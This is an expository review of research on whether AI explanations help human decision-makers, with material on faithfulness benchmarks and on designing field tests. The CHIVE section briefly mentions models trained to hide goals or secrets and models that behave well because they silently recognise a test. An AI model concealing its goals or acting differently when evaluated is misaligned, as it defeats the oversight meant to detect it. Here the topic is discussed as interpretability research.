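The study can't show that the explanations had no effect on decisions, because each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments. The share of fraud caught fell by about 10 percentage points with every explanation method, and even a drop that large could be due to chance. A real benefit or harm of a few points would have been too small to detect.

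Explanations made the analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest loss, though the difference was not significant.

The irrelevant explanations cited facts such as whether the payment amount contained a 4. The fraud analysts rated the information as much worse when the explanations were random or irrelevant, unlike people in the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues, who were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. But the analysts' decisions were no worse with random or irrelevant explanations than with LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. They saw the random and irrelevant explanations last, so they may have learned by then to ignore explanations in general.

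In interviews, one analyst reported working faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense. Another read and double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some analysts checked explanations more carefully than they would have at work, which may have exaggerated the slowdown.

### Which change altered the conclusion?

The researchers made all the changes at once, so the second study can't show which one mattered. They suggest the fraud rate and the outcome measure as possible reasons. But the new measure can't be the whole reason, because explanations didn't improve plain accuracy in the second study either.

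We can test both suggestions by recalculating the first study's results. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, accuracy is 0.15 × the share of fraud caught + 0.85 × the share of honest payments approved. With the first study's rates, this formula gives the accuracy its analysts would have had with the real mix of payments, assuming they behaved the same way.

| Correct decisions | First study, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second study |
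|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Data, score and LIME | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 78.1% | 80.9% |

Changing the mix of payments doesn't by itself remove the gain in the first study, where explanations still appear to add 6 to 8 points. Changing the measure alone doesn't remove it either. If all payments were the same size, the analysts would have lost 13.8% of revenue with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations.

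Analysts did about 10 points better with the score alone in the second study than in the first, while the other rows differ by 3 points or less. The explanations in the first study looked helpful because analysts had done so badly with the score alone.

It's less clear why it went badly. Amarasinghe and colleagues think analysts who expect little fraud may do worse when half the payments are fraudulent. But that should also have hurt them when they had only the data, and those results are almost identical in the two studies. Perhaps the unusual mix mattered only once the analysts saw scores, or they had learned to use the scores by the second study. Chance could also explain it, since the first study's result for the score alone comes from just 200 payments.

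### An algorithm that staff thought they understood

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that staff at a large fashion company accepted fewer recommendations from an algorithm they could understand, and their results were worse. Most of the experiments so far raised the opposite worry, that explanations make people accept too much advice.

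The staff, known as allocators, decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store runs out if they send too few and is left with unsold stock if they send too many. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown's article for MIT's business school, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For example, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% from the latest week to the earliest, a store that sold 10 bags last week and 4 in each of the two weeks before would have an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 7. An allocator can follow this sum and easily think of a reason to disagree with it, such as one group of tourists having bought most of last week's bags.

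For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and data on promotions and holidays. Allocators couldn't easily see how it reached its numbers. The two algorithms performed about equally well, and both made recommendations that conflicted with what the allocators had first thought.

Allocators accepted more of the machine learning model's recommendations, and did better with it, when they felt very uncertain about demand. When allocators overruled the simple algorithm, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

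To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees. Ten were decision makers, and the others were two developers and two managers. The interviews pointed to two reasons:

- **Overconfident troubleshooting.** When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators made up a story about how its inputs had led to the result. They thought they understood the process better than they did, and the story often convinced them to overrule it.
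- **Social proof.** Allocators couldn't question the machine learning model in this way, but they knew that colleagues they respected had helped to develop and test it. That reassured them when they weren't sure what to do.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the two algorithms also used different data and gave different advice, and respected colleagues had worked on the one that was harder to understand. Any of these differences could have affected acceptance. Even algorithms with similar overall accuracy can make different mistakes. For example, a three-week average can't account for an upcoming holiday, so an allocator who notices this has a good reason to overrule it and may trust it less afterwards.

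The interviews support the researchers' account, but people don't always know why they accepted or rejected advice. An experiment that gave all allocators the machine learning model, but showed explanations only to a random half, would isolate the effect of the explanations. Telling a random half about their colleagues' involvement would isolate the effect of social proof.

### Heat maps in a factory and on X-rays

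The clearest success comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They ran two realistic tests, one with 48 factory workers at Siemens in Switzerland and one with 113 radiologists in the United States. In both tests, all participants saw the same AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a possible problem. A random half also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the score.

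The factory workers had 35 minutes to check 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as a missing component. Each picture appeared beside one of a faultless board, as in their normal work. The heat map marked where the board being checked seemed to differ from a faultless one. The radiologists also had 35 minutes to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one.

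With so few defects, someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases found and the share of faultless cases approved. By this measure, approving everything scores 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
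| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists, without slowing either group down. Both gains were statistically significant. With heat maps, 73% of the workers did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. People beat their AI in few of the experiments in earlier sections.

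The workers followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. The second result is based on few mistakes, though, because the AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 pictures, with 2 missed defects and 3 false alarms. Many workers judged those five pictures, but different mistakes could have been harder to catch.

The heat map helped the radiologists only by reducing false alarms. They found the same share of lesions with or without it. Judging from the figures, they wrongly flagged about 10 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays when they had the heat map and about 14 when they didn't. That reduction could save patients unnecessary scans.

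The radiologists also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, so over-reliance rose by about 7 points. Overall accuracy still rose, from about 71% to 79%, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. The calculation is the same as for the explanation effect (0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8 points). If both changes stayed the same size, heat maps would improve accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. The rise in over-reliance is again based on only five images. In two of them the AI's mistake was a missed lesion, the more dangerous kind of error.

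If the radiologists had agreed with the AI on every X-ray, their accuracy would have been 90%, but they would have found only 5 of the 7 lesions. They actually found more than 6 on average. Senoner and colleagues think radiologists prefer a false alarm to a missed lesion, which would explain why they often flagged X-rays that the AI classified as clear.

Defects and lesions were more common in the tests than in ordinary work, and nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. The factory test was close to the workers' real job, with familiar products and a similar interface. The radiologists worked through an online survey, and a recruitment firm paid them the same regardless of how well they did.

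Gains may be smaller elsewhere. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations added only 1.5 points of accuracy. Its participants also saw a deliberately biased AI, which may have made them trust the explanations less.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe another clinical study, in which five anaesthetists used data recorded during operations to look for signs that patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But none of them saw the predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement.

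### What separates the successes from the failures?

The studies most likely differ in whether people can check the explanation quickly. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that a new account raised the score can confirm that the account is new, but many honest customers also have new accounts. The analyst could also already see the account's history on the screen, so the explanation mostly added more to read. The five earlier studies that Alufaisan and colleagues compared fit this pattern too.

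A heat map also shows where the suspected fault is, which the score doesn't. Senoner and colleagues argue that the map adds nothing to what the AI already has, because it comes from the same model. But the location is new and useful to the worker. Any pointer to the right spot might have helped as much, whether or not it explained the score.

X-rays probably fall in between. A heat map can show a radiologist which shadow led the AI to flag the X-ray, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. The radiologists had no image of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. That might be why the workers caught more of the AI's mistakes with heat maps and the radiologists caught fewer, although the researchers didn't test this.

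The allocators had even less to check the forecast against, because next week's sales were not yet known. They could see how the simple algorithm worked but not whether its forecast was right, so they relied on their own stories about demand.

The quality of the advice matters too. Siemens's workers saw every kind of product, and the AI was right about 97.5% of them, so an explanation that made them agree with it more often was bound to improve their decisions. Fraud analysts mainly see payments that the model can't classify with confidence. A list of six reasons for a middling score may include some that point to fraud and others to an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this kind of explanation may not suit such cases.

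Professional expertise doesn't explain the difference, since the fraud analysts were experts too. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory test with online workers who had no experience of circuit boards, and the heat map still raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Quizbowl novices, by contrast, often accepted their computer teammate's wrong answers. Judging whether a snippet of text fits a trivia clue takes more knowledge than seeing that a component is missing.

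These studies differ in so many ways that none of these reasons is certain. A better test would stay within one job and vary only how easily people can check the explanation. The fraud analysts' suggestions would be a good place to start. They asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the payment data, a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been, and a single window with the most important details so they wouldn't have to scroll through the whole payment.

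## What can a benchmark detect that users cannot?

A fraud analyst can confirm that an account is new, but not that its newness raised the model's fraud score. To find that out, someone has to change the input and run the model again.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On one prompt, which asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14, the model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show being a big hit. A reader would have found this sensible, but the show's place on the list mattered more. The model picked the show in 30 of 30 attempts when it was first on the list and in 4 of 30 when it was last.

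### What readers miss

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can identify which sentences in a model's reasoning caused later ones, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took the reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, the deleted sentence counted as a cause.

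Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On questions where at least half chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though it seems to depend on an earlier sentence that gives the distance. The example also shows how demanding the test was, because deleting the "Hmm" remark changed what the model wrote next but not necessarily the answer it reached.

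Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = share reaching that answer from just after the step − share from just before it

In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because each raised the possibility of an error. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

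Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. A benchmark therefore has to rerun the model, as deletion tests do, to detect unfaithful explanations reliably.

### Persuasion in two news experiments

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 online workers to label short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each person labelled three extracts and rated their confidence, then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o and did both again. Half saw one-sentence explanations and half saw three bullet points. Political leaning is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers used the publisher's rating on AllSides, a media-rating site, as a reference.

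| | AI label matched the reference | AI label did not match |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels that matched, before seeing the AI's | 68% | 26% |
| People's labels that matched, afterwards | 76% | 18% |
| Average rise in confidence (seven-point scale) | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Confidence rose just as much when the AI's label did not match the reference as when it did. People changed 37 of 186 labels after detailed explanations and 14 of 186 after brief ones. Of the 37 changes, 14 were to the reference label, 14 were away from it, and 9 were from one non-matching label to another, so agreement with the reference did not increase.

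The study separated AI labels that matched the reference from those that didn't, but it didn't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. An explanation can be an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong label. No group saw the label alone, so we can't calculate the effect of the explanation. Some of the added confidence may have come from the label, or from reading the extract a second time.

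*Plausibility Machines* (Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 504 American adults. Participants rated the bias of a news article before and after reading an explanation of its bias. Some explanations came from a language model and others from an expert, but the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group received no explanation.

Explanations changed how biased people thought the articles were, but only the language model's explanations raised perceived bias significantly. People's ratings generally moved closer to those of experts after an explanation. But for articles with little or no bias, the model's explanations led people to see bias that experts did not. The researchers had prompted the model to identify bias, and it did so however little there was. They present the finding about low-bias articles as a description of the data,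 not as a tested difference.

This trial came closer to separating correct explanations from incorrect ones, because an explanation that describes bias in a neutral article is wrong about the article, and experts can catch that error by reading. But the trial didn't test whether the explanation reflected how the model had classified the article, which experts can't determine from the text. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) notes that earlier work on explaining bias detectors also looked almost entirely at plausibility.

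Plausible but unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, compared such "bogus" explanations with no explanation in a task where people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw bogus explanations than when they saw none, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition.

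Unfaithful explanations that persuade people can score well on the wrong outcome measure. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators' agreement with the AI rose from 61% to 72% with GPT-4o's news explanations, but their labels matched the reference 47% of the time both before and after. A company that measured only agreement would have judged the explanations a success. Netflix's count of extra plays has the same weakness.

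### Changing the prompt to test an explanation

An explanation of one answer usually implies something about other answers. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, it should also answer that penguins can. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A language model generates related questions, and people infer from the explanation how the model being tested would answer them. The score, called precision, is the share of these inferences that match the model's real answers.

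Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, where guessing would score about 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but would have led a reader to predict the wrong answer to the pork belly question. Precision did not correlate with plausibility across explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more precise.

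Karvonen and colleagues applied the same idea to strange behaviour in realistic use. Their benchmark, CHIVE, takes most of its prompts from real chatbot conversations and builds its questions in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An agent based on Opus proposes explanations and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers each time. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
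4. A judging model checks how well the experiments support the final explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported cases.

One conversation included a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the numbers 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. Changes that tested other explanations had less effect. The error was just as common when the agent removed the surrounding code, and it still appeared in 73% of answers when the agent added a comment about what each number did.

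The researchers determine the correct answers only from the measured effects of the edits, because the agent's explanation may be incomplete. Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers leave out the cases in between so that chance is unlikely to decide the right answer. They also remove edits that change several things at once, effects that don't recur on a second attempt, and behaviour with only a vague cause. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 passed the filters.

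### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to compare three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into separate features, each with a short label.

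A "predictor" model read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could consult one of the tools up to five times. For comparison, it also made estimates without a tool. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

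| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone, and the two autoencoders made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 claims where the edit mattered, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only three.

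Plausible explanations could mislead the predictor, much as they mislead people. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a channel on Twitch, a video-streaming site, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma entered "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had predicted correctly from the conversation alone.

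Qwen3-8B's explanations of its own behaviour were no better, and didn't help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained Qwen on the agent's findings, its explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. A different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The researchers found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of why it does things.

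### What would a good score prove?

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a good score on CHIVE has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They justify the benchmark by pointing to questions that can't be checked this way. Developers already use such tools to ask, for example, whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. A benchmark can at least grade the tools on questions of the same form whose answers are known. Developers would then have reason to trust a tool somewhat more on the uncheckable questions if it scored well, and less if it scored badly.

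The argument depends on how closely questions with an answer key resemble those without one, and the researchers' own evidence gives some reason for doubt. Similar tools had done well on an earlier proxy, the auditing game, in which researchers train a model to hide a goal or a secret and see whether a tool helps an investigator find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is easier because a planted secret shows up in the activations as an idea that doesn't belong in the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which of many details mattered. They also cite a training method that gained 35 points when the cause was a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. If success on those proxies didn't carry over to a broader test, success on CHIVE might not carry over to questions without an answer key.

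Failure on CHIVE isn't conclusive either. Unspoken recognition of a test may be more like a planted secret than a misleading variable name, since it would appear in the activations but not in the text. A tool might detect it reliably and still add nothing on CHIVE. But detecting it wouldn't show that it caused the good behaviour. The tools' output nearly always lacked that causal link, so this part of the negative result probably does carry over.

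A correct tool can also fail to improve predictions. The predictors already scored about 0.8 from the conversation, so a true explanation that repeated what they could see would add nothing. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

Researchers could test the proxy argument by scoring many tools on CHIVE and on models with hidden causes known only to the people who trained them. If the same tools did well on both, a good CHIVE score would be stronger evidence that a tool can find hidden causes. The scores of the three tools tested so far are too close to rank them usefully.

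### Is a faithful explanation worth having if nobody can use it?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, want researchers to look beyond faithfulness and ask whether an explanation helps people decide and act. They propose treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh. A doctor could read the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide, even if that evidence had not influenced the model.

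They also doubt that the usual faithfulness tests work on language models. Removing a comma or asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. A model may also answer from memory after researchers have deleted the relevant words. CHIVE partly addresses this objection by collecting 30 answers for each version of a prompt and dropping effects that don't recur, but a deletion test based on a single answer is more vulnerable to it.

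There is some evidence that balanced arguments help people who can't check an answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The rates below for wrong answers follow from the published scores.

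| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the arguments for and against clearly moved both rates in the right direction, but with 25 people in each group, the drop from 53% to 47% could easily be chance. People who saw the full reasoning judged equally well overall (60.4% correct), mainly because they accepted more of the right answers.

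Whether an explanation has to be faithful depends on what the reader will do with it. Someone who wants to know what randomNum returns can use a clear walk through the arithmetic to work out the range, even if the model didn't use that arithmetic to reach its answer. But a developer who wants to stop Gemma making the mistake needs to know what actually caused it. Adding a comment to explain the two numbers, though a reasonable guess at a fix, would have left most of the errors in place.

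Auditors, like the developer, need a faithful explanation. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant and gives lack of experience as the reason. The applicant may have little experience, and the rejection may even be justified, so a manager who checks the reason against the CV will find nothing wrong. If the model was reacting to the applicant's name, an auditor can discover this by changing the name and running the model again. The applicant also needs a faithful explanation, because gaining more experience won't help if the name was the problem.

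Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this. They say actionability complements faithfulness but doesn't replace it, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems too strong for their example of the doctor, who can check the medical evidence independently, but it is right for the auditor and the rejected applicant, who want to know about the model itself.

An explanation can also be useful to someone other than the person who sees the output. Few people who ask Gemma about a piece of code would benefit from knowing how it responds to variable names, but its developers could use that finding to write better training examples. The objection is stronger against the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The tools' output may accurately describe a model's activations, but capable predictors couldn't use it to work out what the model would do,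 so an auditor trying to do the same would probably gain little from it.

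## How should a field test of explanations be designed and read?

A faithful explanation may still not help its readers, and only a test with those readers can show whether it does. Many tests so far have lacked a useful comparison group or had too few participants to detect a realistic effect. Designers can avoid most of these problems before the test begins, starting by choosing what to measure.

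### The decision and the outcome

Designers should settle which decision they want to improve, and how they will measure improvement, before they choose an explanation. Otherwise it is easy to pick an outcome that flatters the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, list five purposes that call for different measures:

- **Improving a model:** how well the model performs after a developer has used the explanation to change it
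- **Teaching:** how well the learner later does without the AI
- **Relying on the AI appropriately:** how good people's decisions are when they work with it
- **Advising people how to change a result, such as a rejected loan:** whether they follow the advice, multiplied by what they gain from it
- **Engagement:** how much people use the service

The outcome a test measures can also be too narrow. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new recommender at Google News with 10,000 users. Clicks on the recommended stories rose by 30%, but clicks on the site as a whole did not, so the recommendations had apparently drawn readers away from other sections. An explanation for one film could likewise draw users away from the films around it.

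If some errors cost more than others, designers should also set those costs before the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues consulted the fraud analysts about them only afterward, which would have been a problem if the conclusion had depended on the costs.

### What each comparison isolates

Suppose an insurer randomly divides its claims staff into four groups and counts correct decisions. The figures are invented.

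| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 70% |
| Advice alone | 76% |
| Advice with an uninformative explanation | 77% |
| Advice with the real explanation | 80% |

The advice adds 6 points (76 − 70), and the explanation effect is 4 points (80 − 76). Of those 4 points, 3 come from the explanation's content (80 − 77) and 1 comes from having any explanation on the screen (77 − 76), which might make people slow down or trust the system more. The insurer can also score the AI's advice by itself on the same claims, without recruiting anyone.

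With only the top and bottom rows, the insurer would measure a gain of 10 points and might credit all of it to the explanation. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people judged health claims with an AI fact-checker. Advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs about as much as advice with no explanation. More plausible explanations changed them more, but the explanation's quality mattered much less than whether people got the AI's advice at all.

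An uninformative explanation used for comparison should take up as much space and time as the real one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people two chess tactics by recommending moves. Some people saw no explanation, some saw an empty one (that the move was the most advantageous), and some saw a useful one that named the tactic. In a later test without help, average scores for speed and accuracy were 0.110 for people who had seen no explanation, 0.102 for those who had seen empty ones, and 0.129 for those who had seen useful ones. Only the difference between the empty and useful explanations was significant. Most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so empty explanations interrupted people in the same way as useful ones, which makes them a fairer comparison than no explanation.

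The chess researchers analysed only 208 of 371 test attempts after dropping those that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. Explanations may affect who finishes, so researchers should also report results for everyone they assigned.

### Randomising people or cases

Researchers can give each person one version for the whole test, or show the same person an explanation on a random selection of cases. Randomising cases takes fewer people and removes differences in skill between groups, but people may apply what they learn from an explanation to cases without one. For example, an analyst who sees that the model relies on delivery addresses may check them on the next payment, even if it comes without an explanation.

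The second fraud study had only three analysts, so it had to randomise payments instead of analysts. It also ran its conditions in a fixed order, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the explanations. *CoAX* (2026) reports a compromise in which 335 people predicted an AI's decisions. Each person was given one type of explanation or none, so nothing they learned from one type could affect their results with another. Those given explanations then made predictions both with and without them, in random order.

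Randomising cases also works where only a few people can make the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of hearings, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person without payment. Decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge could see it and 69.9% of the time when the judge could not, but decisions made with it were no more accurate.

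Measuring accuracy was difficult because nobody knows how the people who faced cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it. Researchers can still measure the change in errors if they randomise which cases include the recommendation. Suppose 80 of every 100 people would behave well after release. If the judge releases 60 of those 80 without the recommendation and 63 with it, the number who wrongly face bail falls from 20 to 17. Researchers can't observe the 80, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they calculate the difference of 3. The same reasoning applies to blocked payments and rejected loans. To test an explanation this way, researchers would show the recommendation in every case and the explanation in a random half.

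### Who saw the explanation?

When few people see an explanation, as at Blendle, its effect on them can disappear in the average for everyone. The product should therefore record each time an explanation appears and, in the comparison group, each time one would have appeared. Researchers can then compare the people who reached that point in each group.

Comparing users with and without explanations is harder if people have to click an icon to see one, since the group without explanations has nothing to click. One solution is to give that group an identical icon that opens an uninformative explanation. The two versions look the same until someone opens them, so the people who open each version should be similar. That holds only for the first click, because an uninformative explanation may put people off opening another.

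### Right and wrong advice

Researchers should report how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, with the number of cases behind each rate. A reader can then use the formula for the explanation effect to estimate what would happen with a more or less accurate AI.

A good AI makes few mistakes, which leaves little wrong advice to study. In the radiologists' test, the AI made only five mistakes. Adding more wrong cases gives a better estimate, but people may trust an AI less when it is often wrong. If there is time, it is safer to include more cases of every kind.

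### How many people does a test need?

For a yes/no outcome, such as whether someone opens an article, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of people who say yes without the explanation, and *d* is the smallest absolute difference the test should detect. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) shows where the 16 comes from. This multiplier gives a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. These two rates correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

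With a base rate of 30%, 16*p*(1 − *p*) is 3.36, which gives these group sizes:

| Relative lift | Absolute difference *d* | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.0009 | 4.1 million |
| 1% | 0.003 | 373,000 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 150 |

Netflix reported a 0.3% lift in sessions ending in a play. A test needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large.

A small study with a null result shows only that the effect is probably not very large. With 100 people per group, a study can reliably detect a rise from a base rate of 30% to 48%, but not a much smaller one. If it finds no difference, the margin of error is still about 13 points either way. Researchers should report that range rather than say the explanation had no effect.

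Significant results from small tests can mislead too, because only an overestimate is large enough to reach significance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a web page that supposedly raised sales or sign-ups by 337%, based on 12 successes among 75 visitors compared with 3 among 82. They calculate that the test had about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic effect. Even if a third of ideas like this one worked, a significant result would be a false alarm 63% of the time.

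Another small test, with 919 visits, found that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was significant.

By the same formula, studying a subgroup requires a larger sample. To detect a fall from about 50% to about 40% in the share of fraud caught, researchers would need 400 fraudulent payments per condition. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, they would have to review about 2,700 payments to find that many, compared with the 500 in the second fraud study.

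Explanations that users don't see increase the required sample size just as much. If only a tenth of users see an explanation, a 10% lift among them is a 1% lift for the whole group, which takes 373,000 people per group to detect. Comparing only those who reached the explanation takes 3,700 such users per group, or about 37,000 users per group in total.

The formula uses the number of independent people, not the number of clicks. Forty people who make 20 decisions each provide less information than 800 people who make one each, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Researchers should also check that each group is the size they planned. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues describe an advertising study that planned an even split but showed one version 65,495 times and the other 83,331 times. A gap that large was very unlikely to arise by chance, and it occurred because the advertising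 system had been choosing who saw each version.

### How much could an explanation help?

Before a test, researchers can estimate how much room there is for an explanation to improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, do this by imagining a perfect reasoner who knows how the information in a case relates to the right answer. They define three values:

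- **Theoretical value** is the reasoner's score with all the information in each case, minus the score from knowing only how common each answer is.
- **Human-complementary value** is the reasoner's score with all the information, minus the score from seeing only the decisions people made without the explanation. It measures what people are missing.
- **Behavioural value** is people's actual score with the explanation, minus their score without it. This is the explanation effect.

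Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake. Someone who knows only this can be right 50% of the time. If the perfect reasoner would be right 90% of the time, the theoretical value is 40 points. If people are right 60% of the time and nothing more can be learned from their verdicts, the human-complementary value is 30 points. An explanation that raises their accuracy to 68% has a behavioural value of 8 points, about a quarter of those 30.

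The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the case and the model's output, so the explanation gives a perfect reasoner no new information. It can help people only because they overlook things or reason badly. Researchers can therefore estimate the first two values from past cases and a pilot in which people decide without explanations. Guo and colleagues recommend doing this first.

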